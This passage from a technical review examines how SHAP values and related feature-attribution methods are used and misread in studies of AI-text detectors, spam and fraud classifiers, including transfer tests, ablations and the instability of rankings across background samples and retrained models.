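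Martin and Haufe's main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. Under their assumptions, a reading of 140 means a 93% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrates, but only a 2% chance after one with 100 grams, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Martin and Haufe's version measures what each feature reveals about diabetes when someone sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets a value of zero. Glucose still gets credit for what it reveals once breakfast is known.

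This requires a correct diagram of what causes what, which is hard to draw for text features. The method also violates efficiency. For the text with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, it assigns 0.82 to $x_1$ and zero to $x_2$, so the values do not add up to the output of 1.

The two sides agree on the numbers in the table but disagree about which measures should be called "importance". For a detector, it is safer to avoid the word and state the claim in full. High permutation importance for text length means that the detector makes more errors when the lengths are shuffled. It does not mean that AI-written texts are longer, or even that the detector flags long texts more often. The detector might use length only to correct for its effect on word variety, giving the longer of two equally varied texts a higher score while flagging long and short texts at the same rate.

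The same caution applies to a feature such as the writer's first language. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that a model may use a protected attribute to remove its influence on another feature. So high importance, like a SHAP value of zero, doesn't prove whether a model is fair.

Ewald and colleagues prove that the two readings agree when a feature is independent of all the others within each class. Non-zero permutation importance then implies an association with the label. Text features will rarely meet this condition, since length and word variety, for example, are related within both human-written and AI-written texts. An analyst making a claim about AI writing should therefore compare the feature in labelled human and AI texts. If length has high permutation importance but the same distribution in both classes, the classifier is probably using it to correct for another feature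 or in combination with one.

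## Attribution studies of working detectors

Researchers who compute SHAP values for a working detector usually want to know what it has learned. They often conclude that it relies on a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in one dataset but has little to do with what the detector should detect. They can test this conclusion by running the detector on data from another source (a transfer test), changing the suspected cue in the input (an intervention), or retraining the detector without the cue (an ablation).

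### Different leading features on two benchmarks

Pudasaini and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each of two benchmarks. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction. COLING contains shorter texts, many from Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. For each benchmark, the researchers removed the least useful of 38 features until 30 remained. The features with the highest SHAP values were the variety of parts of speech on PAN CLEF, and the number of paragraphs and the compressibility of the text on COLING. They concluded that the detectors had learned patterns specific to each dataset rather than general signs of AI writing.

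They also ran each detector on the other benchmark. The table gives F1 scores for the AI class, which combine the share of AI-written texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were AI-written.

| Classifier | Trained on PAN CLEF, tested on PAN CLEF | Trained on PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
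| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

The detectors trained on PAN CLEF performed much worse on COLING, but those trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that detectors may learn more general cues from COLING's more varied texts, or that COLING is the harder benchmark.

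A third possibility is that the detectors trained on COLING flag nearly everything. If a share $p$ of the texts is AI-written, a program that flags every text catches all of them and a share $p$ of its flags are correct, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. About 64% of the PAN CLEF evaluation texts are AI-written, which gives an F1 of 78.4 out of 100. Three of the four detectors trained on COLING score within two points of that. The random forest's errors also fit this explanation, since on 10,000 COLING texts it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written ones, or 74%. Flagging every COLING text would have scored 77, slightly below the random forest's 80 and well above the 67.23 that XGBoost scored on COLING after training on PAN CLEF. XGBoost's failure to transfer from PAN CLEF to COLING is real, but the good scores from COLING to PAN CLEF are weak evidence that anything transferred.

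The same caution applies to the test on newer language models. Pudasaini and colleagues collected texts from three models released after both benchmarks and counted how many of these texts each benchmark's best detector missed.

| Source of the texts | Number of texts | Missed by the PAN CLEF detector | Missed by the COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
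| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. Even for Gemini, with only 228 texts, the 95% interval around 18.40% runs from roughly 13% to 23%. But the test contains no human-written texts, so a detector that flags every text would score perfectly. The COLING detector's miss rates may be low partly because it tends to flag human-written texts too.

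The transfer tests would have revealed the failure on COLING without any SHAP values, and comparing the rankings adds less than it seems to. The researchers selected features separately for each benchmark, so a feature can be missing from one ranking only because a near-duplicate was selected instead. Many of the features overlap heavily, such as the counts of characters, words and distinct words. The rankings also have no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how much they would differ between two samples from the same benchmark.

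There is also a problem with the leading feature on PAN CLEF, the variety of parts of speech. The paper defines it as the entropy of categories such as noun and verb, and reports averages of 2.2 to 2.3 on PAN CLEF and 12.0 on COLING. Entropy in bits cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories, so an average of 12 would require about 4,000 categories, while English taggers use a few dozen. The software must have calculated something else on COLING. If the transfer tests used the same values, detectors trained on values near 2 were tested on values near 12, and part of the fall in F1 comes from that mismatch rather than from differences in the writing.

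Another result in the paper casts some doubt on the idea that the detectors learned only the habits of PAN CLEF. On Ghostbuster, a third collection, the support vector machine trained on PAN CLEF averaged an F1 of 64.0, but a combination of all four classifiers reached 94.6. The combination can only be right about a text if at least one of its members is. Between them, the other three classifiers must therefore have been right about most of the texts that the support vector machine got wrong, although they were trained on the same PAN CLEF data.

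The SHAP analysis is most useful for identifying paragraph count as a possible source of error. Half of the AI texts the COLING random forest caught had a single paragraph, and so did half of the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly passed had a median of 17 paragraphs. Pudasaini and colleagues call the feature a formatting artefact and the first of three causes of the detector's errors. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the groups are defined by the detector's own decisions and anything correlated with those decisions will differ between them. The wrongly flagged human texts were also shorter, averaging 221 words against 421 for those it passed. Removing the line breaks from human texts and resubmitting them would separate the effect of paragraph count from that of length, because it leaves every word in place.

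### Patterns named from token attributions

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, named the patterns they saw in SHAP plots. Their detectors were the language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which they trained further to tell AI text from human text. One training set, HC3 PLUS, consists mainly of answers to questions, and the other, artem9k, is more varied. The test set had 1,199 news articles by people and 3,597 by the language models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, all cut to a little over 150 words. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks the texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

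| Detector | Training set | Human articles flagged | AI articles caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | HC3 PLUS | 0.08% | 46% | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | HC3 PLUS | 43.37% | 99.7% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa | artem9k | 0.08% | 48% | 0.995 |

The two RoBERTa rows suggest that varied training data cut the false alarms from 520 articles to one. But DistilBERT also flagged only one human article after training on HC3 PLUS, so the narrow training set doesn't lead to false alarms by itself. Morloher and colleagues trained each detector once, and a second run with a different random start might have given different results.

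They then added up token attributions over 50 AI articles that RoBERTa had detected. The words that contributed most to the "AI" label included "If", "interested" and "questions". They read these as traces of closing lines that invite the reader to get in touch, and call this the "Call-to-Action" syndrome of chatbots. The ranking of the words is uncertain with only 50 texts, but the prompt is a larger problem. It told the models to write as a community reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news from HuffPost. An invitation to get in touch suits a neighbourhood app, so the detector may have picked up an effect of the prompt. The paper lists this among its limitations.

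A second proposed pattern, "Specificity Bias", is that invented names and places make an AI article look human. In one article that both detectors missed, the words pushing towards "human" included the names of a courthouse and a judge. In another, the word that pushed most strongly towards "human" was the surname Harding. But "Sally" was among the words that pushed towards "AI" in the 50 pooled texts, and "John" did the same in a Wikipedia article by a human author. Those two names could be used to argue for the opposite bias.

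RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.995 means that it scores a random AI article above a random human one 99.5% of the time. Even the 52% of AI articles it missed must therefore outscore human ones in at least 99% of pairs. It missed them because the threshold of 0.5 was too high for this kind of text, which a list of influential words cannot show.

The third pattern, the "Wikipedia Paradox", is that formal human writing triggers the detector because its style is too even, or low in burstiness. RoBERTa trained on artem9k flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions, or 17%, a serious failure that can be found without SHAP values. The explanation is much less certain. Morloher and colleagues say that they did not measure burstiness. Their evidence is a few individual articles, and in the one they discuss, "John", "original" and "an" all have an attribution of +0.0149. The identical values suggest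 that SHAP's partition method ran out of queries before it reached single words and divided a group's attribution evenly among its words. If so, the plot doesn't show that any of those three words mattered individually. Morloher and colleagues propose the right test, which is to compare burstiness in the 339 flagged articles with burstiness in those that passed.

### The same leading features in 14 conditions

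Shan and colleagues concluded that word variety and entropy form a consistent "stylometric footprint" of AI-generated text, which seems to contradict Pudasaini and colleagues. They trained their 14-feature detector in 14 conditions: once on all the data, once for each of five kinds of text, and once for each of eight language models. Word variety was among the five most important features in 13 conditions, and entropy in 12. A feature ranked at random would be in the top five in about five conditions.

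They also checked whether text length explained this result, since word variety and entropy both depend on it. Without the two features that count words and sentences, accuracy fell only from 91.74% to 90.98%, and word variety and entropy remained the most important features. They then divided the texts into four groups by length and trained a detector on each. Word variety ranked first in all four. These are good tests because either could have shown that length was responsible.

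The rest of the ranking was much less stable. Correlations between the rankings of two conditions ranged from −0.55 to 0.86, with a median of 0.43. The lowest was between scientific abstracts and texts by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Even word variety varied widely in importance. Scrambling its values before retraining lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B but not at all for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In a smaller test on a commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, word variety came fourth, behind the share of consonants, a readability formula and the share of vowels.

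The two papers disagree partly because they summarise similar results differently. Shan and colleagues counted how often their two best features ranked in the top five, while Pudasaini and colleagues looked at which features ranked first. If Shan and colleagues had compared only scientific abstracts with GPT-OSS-120B in their data, they could have concluded that the important features differ markedly between datasets.

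The lists of features differ too. Shan and colleagues removed the most redundant features and used the same 14 throughout, so no feature was missing from one ranking because of a separate selection. But none of the 14 measures paragraphs. Their detector might have relied on the number of paragraph breaks if it had been given that feature, and a ranking of the other 14 can't show whether it would have.

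How the researchers built their datasets probably matters even more. All the AI texts in Shan and colleagues' main experiment were generated with the same software, settings and maximum length, and the eight conditions that each used one language model share a pool of about 5,000 human texts. PAN CLEF and COLING come from separate teams who chose different sources, and PAN CLEF includes human authors who were deliberately disguising their style. Rankings should agree more across parts of one collection than across two collections. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that the rankings correlated at 0.92 when Shan and colleagues left out one language model at a time, since any two of those detectors shared six of their seven language models.

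That exercise did not test transfer either, because they evaluated each detector on the remaining models and not on the one they had left out. They did test transfer to AI-edited human texts. Editing raised word variety only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas AI-generated text is high in both. A detector that relies on these two features should therefore miss edited texts, and it did, flagging only 32% even where editing had changed 60–80% of the words. This result supports the importance of the two features better than their rank does, because it confirmed a prediction, based on the ranking, that could have failed on new data.

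To settle the disagreement, someone would have to compute the same features with the same code on both sets of data, train the same classifier on each, and report intervals for the rankings. Shan and colleagues describe their results as associational, meaning that a feature may be predictive without being the reason the two kinds of text differ.

### Checking attributions by ablation

*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, the replication study, added 26 style features to an existing detector, in English and Spanish, and sorted them into seven groups, such as vocabulary, punctuation and readability. It measured each group's importance in three ways, by computing SHAP values, by retraining the detector without the group, and by shuffling the whole group in the finished detector. Vocabulary was the most important of the new groups by all three measures.

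A SHAP plot alone would have shown that vocabulary led the new linguistic features, but the ablation shows that a detector can do almost as well without any of them. When the detector used only linguistic features, removing the vocabulary group lowered its F1 by 0.038 on average. When the detector also had the output of a network that measures how predictable each word is, removing the group lowered F1 by only 0.012. In that second detector, shuffling the vocabulary features lowered F1 by 0.035, while shuffling the predictability scores lowered it by 0.299. Adding all 26 features raised the average F1 by at most 0.025, which is within the variation between three training runs.

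Agreement between importance measures doesn't show that a detector works. The version with only linguistic features was trained on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia, then tested on news and reviews. In English, its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.43 with the new features and 0.41 without them, both below the roughly 0.50 expected from random guessing. The vocabulary group was still the most important of the new groups.

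Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, tested each group of features by training a detector on that group alone. Their full detector combines 15 features of style and readability, six measures of how predictable the sentences are, and the score of a separate neural detector. The average predictability of the sentences had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, but the 15 style features worked best alone, with an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.906 for the neural detector and 0.887 for the predictability measures. The style group's SHAP credit is divided among 15 features, so none of them looks large, and a ranking of single features can hide the strongest group.

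Nobody ran the ablation in the phishing study. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify emails as spam or legitimate. They used three collections: business emails from Enron, an older set of varied emails called SpamAssassin, and recent phishing messages. The best detector, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on all three collections, agreed with 91.3% of the labels in a mixed test set.

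An analyst then looked at SHAP plots for some of the detector's mistakes. In SEARCHSECURITY, a newsletter labelled "spam", the words "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues infer from cases like this that the detector treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, and they call this rule "the direct cause" of its main type of failure.

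A few plots can't show that an email's style affects the detector's score. The words in the example are about security and industry, so topic would explain them as well as style does. A professional security newsletter may also be a legitimate email with the wrong label, in which case the plot explains a correct decision. Bobe and colleagues report many wrong labels in these collections. Rewriting phishing emails in a formal style, while keeping the same links and requests, would show whether style changes the score.

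The section that the paper calls an ablation study is an audit of the labels. The Gemma detector confidently disagreed with 9,834 of 54,743 labels (18%), and Bobe and colleagues treat these emails as possible labelling errors, which they say people would need to check. The figure is hard to reconcile with the test result, where the same detector disagreed with under 9% of labels, even counting disagreements at every level of confidence. The scores also don't include a clean transfer test, because Bobe and colleagues compare detectors trained and tested on Enron with detectors trained and tested on the mixture, so the training and test data change together.

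The researchers came closest to an intervention when they added a single suspicious feature, such as a generic greeting, to a legitimate email and compared the network's attention patterns, which show how strongly it links each word to the others. Some patterns changed as one would expect in a detector of greetings or threats. But the researchers did not report how the spam score changed, and part of a network can react to a greeting without affecting the decision.

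### Explanations shown to reviewers

Banks and online shops often have people review the payments that a fraud detector flags, and explanations could help those reviewers decide. In 2021 Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?*, with fraud analysts and real transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the detector's score, or the data with the score and an explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of that loss.

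Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a design closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything to the score alone. The apparent benefit in the first experiment had depended on details of its design.

These results don't show that the SHAP values were wrong. Even an exact SHAP value only explains why the score is high, while the analyst wants to know whether the payment is fraudulent. The explanation of a false alarm may look just as convincing as that of a real fraud.

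*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares different versions of Shapley values. Analysts see a risk score, a bar chart of the values and a written list of reasons derived from them. They then decide whether the case is a risk and rate their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Only the version of the Shapley values changes between conditions, so the study can show whether the choice of version matters to analysts. One of its two settings is a test system connected to real fraud reviews. Finding out whether any version helps, however, requires a comparison with analysts who see no chart, as in the 2021 experiment. Ratings of confidence and clarity are poor substitutes for accuracy, because a misleading chart can also be clear.

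People who have to judge explanations for legal purposes disagree about SHAP. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One participant thought SHAP made the model understandable, two found it potentially misleading, and several had trouble with the plot. Some said it could still help customers contest a decision by showing them where to ask further questions, which can be useful even when the attribution is wrong.

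Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use a language model to turn an AI-text detector's SHAP values into a short written explanation. Two other language models judged 94.5% and 98.6% of these explanations faithful to the SHAP values. These percentages don't measure whether the detector is right or whether the explanations help anyone judge an essay.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Across these studies, attributions were useful for identifying possible shortcuts but were weak evidence for confirming them, which takes an intervention or a transfer test. These tests measure different things, and a convincing case for a shortcut needs both.

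Testing whether a detector responds to a cue requires changing the cue and running the detector again, because arithmetic on the attributions isn't enough. NOTAI.AI's web interface lets users subtract the SHAP values of chosen features from the detector's output, with a warning that the result is not what the detector would predict without those features. In the example of the A, B, C detector, subtracting A's SHAP value of 0.25 from the text's score of 0.80 leaves 0.55, but removing A from the text lowers the score to 0.20. NOTAI.AI subtracts in log-odds instead of probabilities, which doesn't remove the problem.

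Clark and colleagues' intervention, a watermark test, identified the networks that had learned the shortcut, although the explanations had looked much the same for all the networks.

A transfer test shows whether a detector's reliance on the cue, or on anything else, causes errors on other data. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran such tests on RoBERTa detectors without using attributions. One detector, trained on a benchmark called MAGE, caught 80% of the AI texts in MAGE at a threshold that flagged 1% of the human ones. On another benchmark, FAID, it caught 4% at the same false-alarm rate. A detector trained on a third benchmark, MIRAGE, also caught 4% on FAID, although its AUROC there was a respectable 0.92. Transfer tests should therefore include the low false-alarm rates that a university or a bank would insist on.

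To narrow down the cause, Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, with the same language models throughout. Performance still fell substantially, so a new kind of text is enough on its own to cause the failure. The detectors scored many human texts of the new kind as almost certainly machine-written.

This test can't identify the cue. Detectors could fail on an unfamiliar kind of text because of its paragraph breaks, vocabulary or length, and testing every possibility would take a long time, but SHAP values can shorten the list. In the COLING detector, they rank paragraph count highest. A researcher with only query access can check whether the detector responds to paragraph breaks by joining the paragraphs of texts known to be human, submitting both versions, and seeing whether it flags more of the joined ones. If it does,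 testing it on a collection in which human and AI texts have equally many paragraphs would show how many of its errors come from that response.

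## Rerunning the explanation on the same data

Two analysts who explain the same detector's score for the same essay can get different SHAP values if they draw different background samples from the same data. If the developer then retrains the detector on the same texts with a new random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the values can change again, even if the new detector is just as accurate.

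More queries can reduce the first kind of variation, which is error in measuring one fixed detector. The second kind is a real difference between two detectors, so even a perfect explanation of one may not fit the other.

### Measuring how far two runs differ

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared repeated explanations using three measures. The simplest is the distance between two lists of SHAP values, $\phi$ and $\phi'$:

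$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

The second measure, top-three Jaccard distance, compares only which three features have the largest absolute values. It equals 1 minus the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in either. Replacing one of the three features gives $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$, and replacing all three gives 1. The third measure uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two and so on down the list, with more weight on the top.

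A small distance can hide a completely different top three, as in this invented example:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| E | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| F | 0.047 | 0.052 |

No value changes by more than 0.005 between the two runs, and the distance between the two sets of values is 0.008. But the top three features are A, B and C in the first run and F, E and D in the second, so the Jaccard distance is 1. The distance based on rank-biased overlap is 0.49. Someone who sees only the top three gets two unrelated explanations, while someone who sees the values will conclude both times that the six features matter about equally.

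### New background samples and new training seeds

Hwang and colleagues trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on four datasets. They explained each prediction five times with KernelSHAP, using a new sample of 100 background cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the design behind language models to tabular data.

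| Dataset | Cases | Features | Top three changed | Leading feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |

The top feature rarely changed on the two small datasets, where most changes were in second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious payment problems, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 subsets of that dataset's ten features, so these changes must come from the background sample.

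One possible reason is that only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems. If most predictions are close to the average, SHAP has little to divide among the features, so many SHAP values will be small and nearly equal. Hwang and colleagues found that the values were often small but did not test whether this was because payment problems were rare.

The distance measure showed almost none of this. Hwang and colleagues compared it with a threshold based on randomly dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, and the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But for ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. That is many times larger than the differences that can reorder small attributions, so a distance below the threshold is little evidence that the ranking is stable.

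A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. For one German Credit applicant, the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but two of the five runs had no top-three feature in common. The applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

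To measure the effect of training, Hwang and colleagues kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. Retraining generally changed explanations more than a new background sample did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This may be because more data lead different training runs to similar models, while a sample of 100 background cases remains just as noisy. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

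A test on another small dataset gave a similar result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied neural networks that classify 569 breast tumours from 30 measurements. They counted a pair of features as unstable if more than 10% of runs ranked the two features in the less common order. When they explained one network 20 times with different samples of 50 background cases, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. With 200 background cases, 4% were. When they trained 20 networks, 87% were unstable. These rankings use global importance, which averages over many cases and so removes some of the noise in single explanations.

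### How training reorders correlated features

In boosting, the method behind XGBoost, each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose A and B are two highly correlated measures of vocabulary. A tiny difference in the random subset of texts used to train the first tree may determine which one it uses. If it uses A, then A tends to fit the remaining errors slightly better than B does, so later trees tend to use A too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose this as an important cause of unstable SHAP rankings.

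A test of this idea used artificial data with groups of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9. As a single model gained trees, a growing share of the group's importance went to one feature. Dividing the same number of trees among independent models and averaging the results kept that share flat. A larger model therefore doesn't solve the problem. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the usual practice of choosing the best single model, and 0.977 for averaging over seeds.

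A new seed matters only if training involves random choices. When *The Attribution Impossibility* turned off XGBoost's random sampling of cases and features, 50 seeds produced identical rankings. The choice between A and B is then repeatable but may be just as arbitrary, since slightly different data could reverse it.

Random forests train their trees independently, so many of these arbitrary choices cancel out within one model, and retraining can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on elite football data.

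A correlation over the whole ranking can misrepresent how stable the top features are. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models 100 times each to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air, and compared the SHAP rankings from the first 20 runs. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top fives: two runs typically shared four or five of their top five features, while two runs of one neural network shared only two or three. Most of the 47 features hardly mattered, so their order was largely noise. Balfaqih and Arief also changed the training cases in each run, so the seed is not the only source of these differences.

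### Why one ranking cannot fit every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of interchangeable features can have three properties at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its mean absolute SHAP value.

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
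- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce a model $f$ in which feature $j$ is more important than feature $k$, and another model $f'$ in which $k$ is more important than $j$. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$, so it is not faithful to $f'$. If it puts $k$ first instead, it is not faithful to $f$.

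With the duplicated measurement, $x_1 = x_2$, one training run might produce the model $f = x_1$ and another $f' = x_2$. The two models give the same output on every real case, but each depends entirely on the feature the other ignores.

If two features are interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank above the other, unless they tie. Any fixed order is then wrong for half of the models. High correlation alone does not have this effect. In loan data from Lending Club, a person's age and the length of their credit history correlated at 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order was stable.

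The theorem is correct, but it proves little more than that one list cannot match two models that order the features differently. It doesn't show how often training produces such models.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The full project has 305 theorems and lemmas and assumes 16 axioms without proof. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only that both orders can occur. The check also exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms.

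The numerical bounds depend on much stronger assumptions. Under one bound, the feature that a boosted model chooses first is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as a correlated feature in the same group, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it, and that these split counts follow a particular formula. Lean confirms that the bound follows from these assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured split ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. At a correlation of 0.3, it predicts 1.10, but the measured ratio for the deepest trees was 2.23. The bound is too inaccurate to correct a real detector's importance values.

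### How often features change places

The breast-cancer data contain several measurements of tumour size. Two of them, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", correlate at 0.98 and had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points correlate at 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because their importance differs more.

Of the 435 pairs, 162 (37%) had a flip rate above 10%. However, each model used a different split of the data into training and test cases, so this figure includes the effect of changing the data. When Caraker and colleagues reran the analysis on the same split and changed only the seed, the number fell to 102 pairs (23%).

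Flip rates also depend on the counting method. If 18 of 20 models rank A above B and two rank B above A, then 10% of the models have the less common order, but 36 of the 190 possible pairs of models disagree, which is 19%. The count with fixed data must compare pairs, because its maximum flip rate is 51% and the share of models with the less common order cannot exceed 50%. The earlier count seems to use the share of models. If both counts used the same definition, the drop from 37% would probably be larger.

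Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common ranking of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this rule, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

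The introduction wrongly describes this as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. A dataset counts if it has even one flip-prone pair, including one at the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features also have more chances to count. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, since a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But a stable pair can also exceed the threshold by chance. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they are independent, the chance that at least one is counted is 79%. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. The survey is good evidence that reordering is common somewhere in the ranking, but not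 that most published top features are arbitrary.

### More background cases and queries

For a fixed detector, a larger background sample makes the top-ranked features change less often. On Give Me Some Credit, the FT-Transformer's top three changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. With the full training set as background, the changes disappeared on the diabetes data, but on German Credit the neural networks' top three still changed in 9% to 13% of comparisons. The remaining changes occurred because KernelSHAP evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 feature subsets, a source of error that more background cases cannot remove.

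With 1,600 background cases and 1,024 subsets, explaining one case takes about 1.6 million runs of the model. This may be feasible for a developer but not for an outsider who pays for queries. The number of runs needed also depends on which part of the ranking matters. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found, on hospital data, that the most and least important features kept their ranks more consistently than those in the middle.

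Making the runs agree doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. An analyst can get the same ranking every time by fixing the explainer's seed, but another seed might give a different one. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with K-Means, which replaces the background with a few typical cases. It made runs much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, its top three features differed from those based on the full training set in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For decision trees, the figure was 89% with K-Means and 6% with random background cases.

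### Averaging over retrained models

More queries cannot remove differences between training runs. Caraker and colleagues instead recommend training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. On artificial data with correlations of 0.9, this reduced the average flip rate within groups of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%.

The number of models needed depends on the gap between the two features. If $\Delta$ is the average difference in their importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, then keeping the chance of the wrong order at 5% takes about

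$$M = 2.71 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Twenty-five are enough if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For worst perimeter and worst area the ratio is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. Consistent with this, averaging ten models hardly helped, and averages of 25 still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The paper reports 0% for averages of 50, but this is probably an artefact. There were only 50 models, so every average of 50 different models would be the same. The formula implies an error rate of about 14%.

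If two features are exactly interchangeable, training more models won't settle their order. The average gap between them shrinks towards zero, but its sign remains random, so the analyst should report a tie. Caraker and colleagues report one when the gap is less than about two standard errors, which is a simple version of a formal test of rank. With 25 models, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation, so worst perimeter and worst area would be tied.

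The first-mover paper proposes a more elaborate method called DASH. It trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. On the artificial data, DASH was no more stable than averaging over seeds. On the breast-cancer data, averaging over seeds achieved most of the improvement that DASH did. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.376 for the best single model, about 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.925 for DASH.

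Feature importance averaged over several models may not describe any of them. For the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average gives each feature half of the importance, although each model uses only one feature. The average is a reasonable summary of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is wrong for whichever detector the developer deploys.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging SHAP values across the models gives each applicant a single main reason, but only one model would have made the real decision, and that model might have barely used the feature that ranks highest on average. The applicant needs precise SHAP values for that model, while a researcher studying what such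 models usually learn needs the average.

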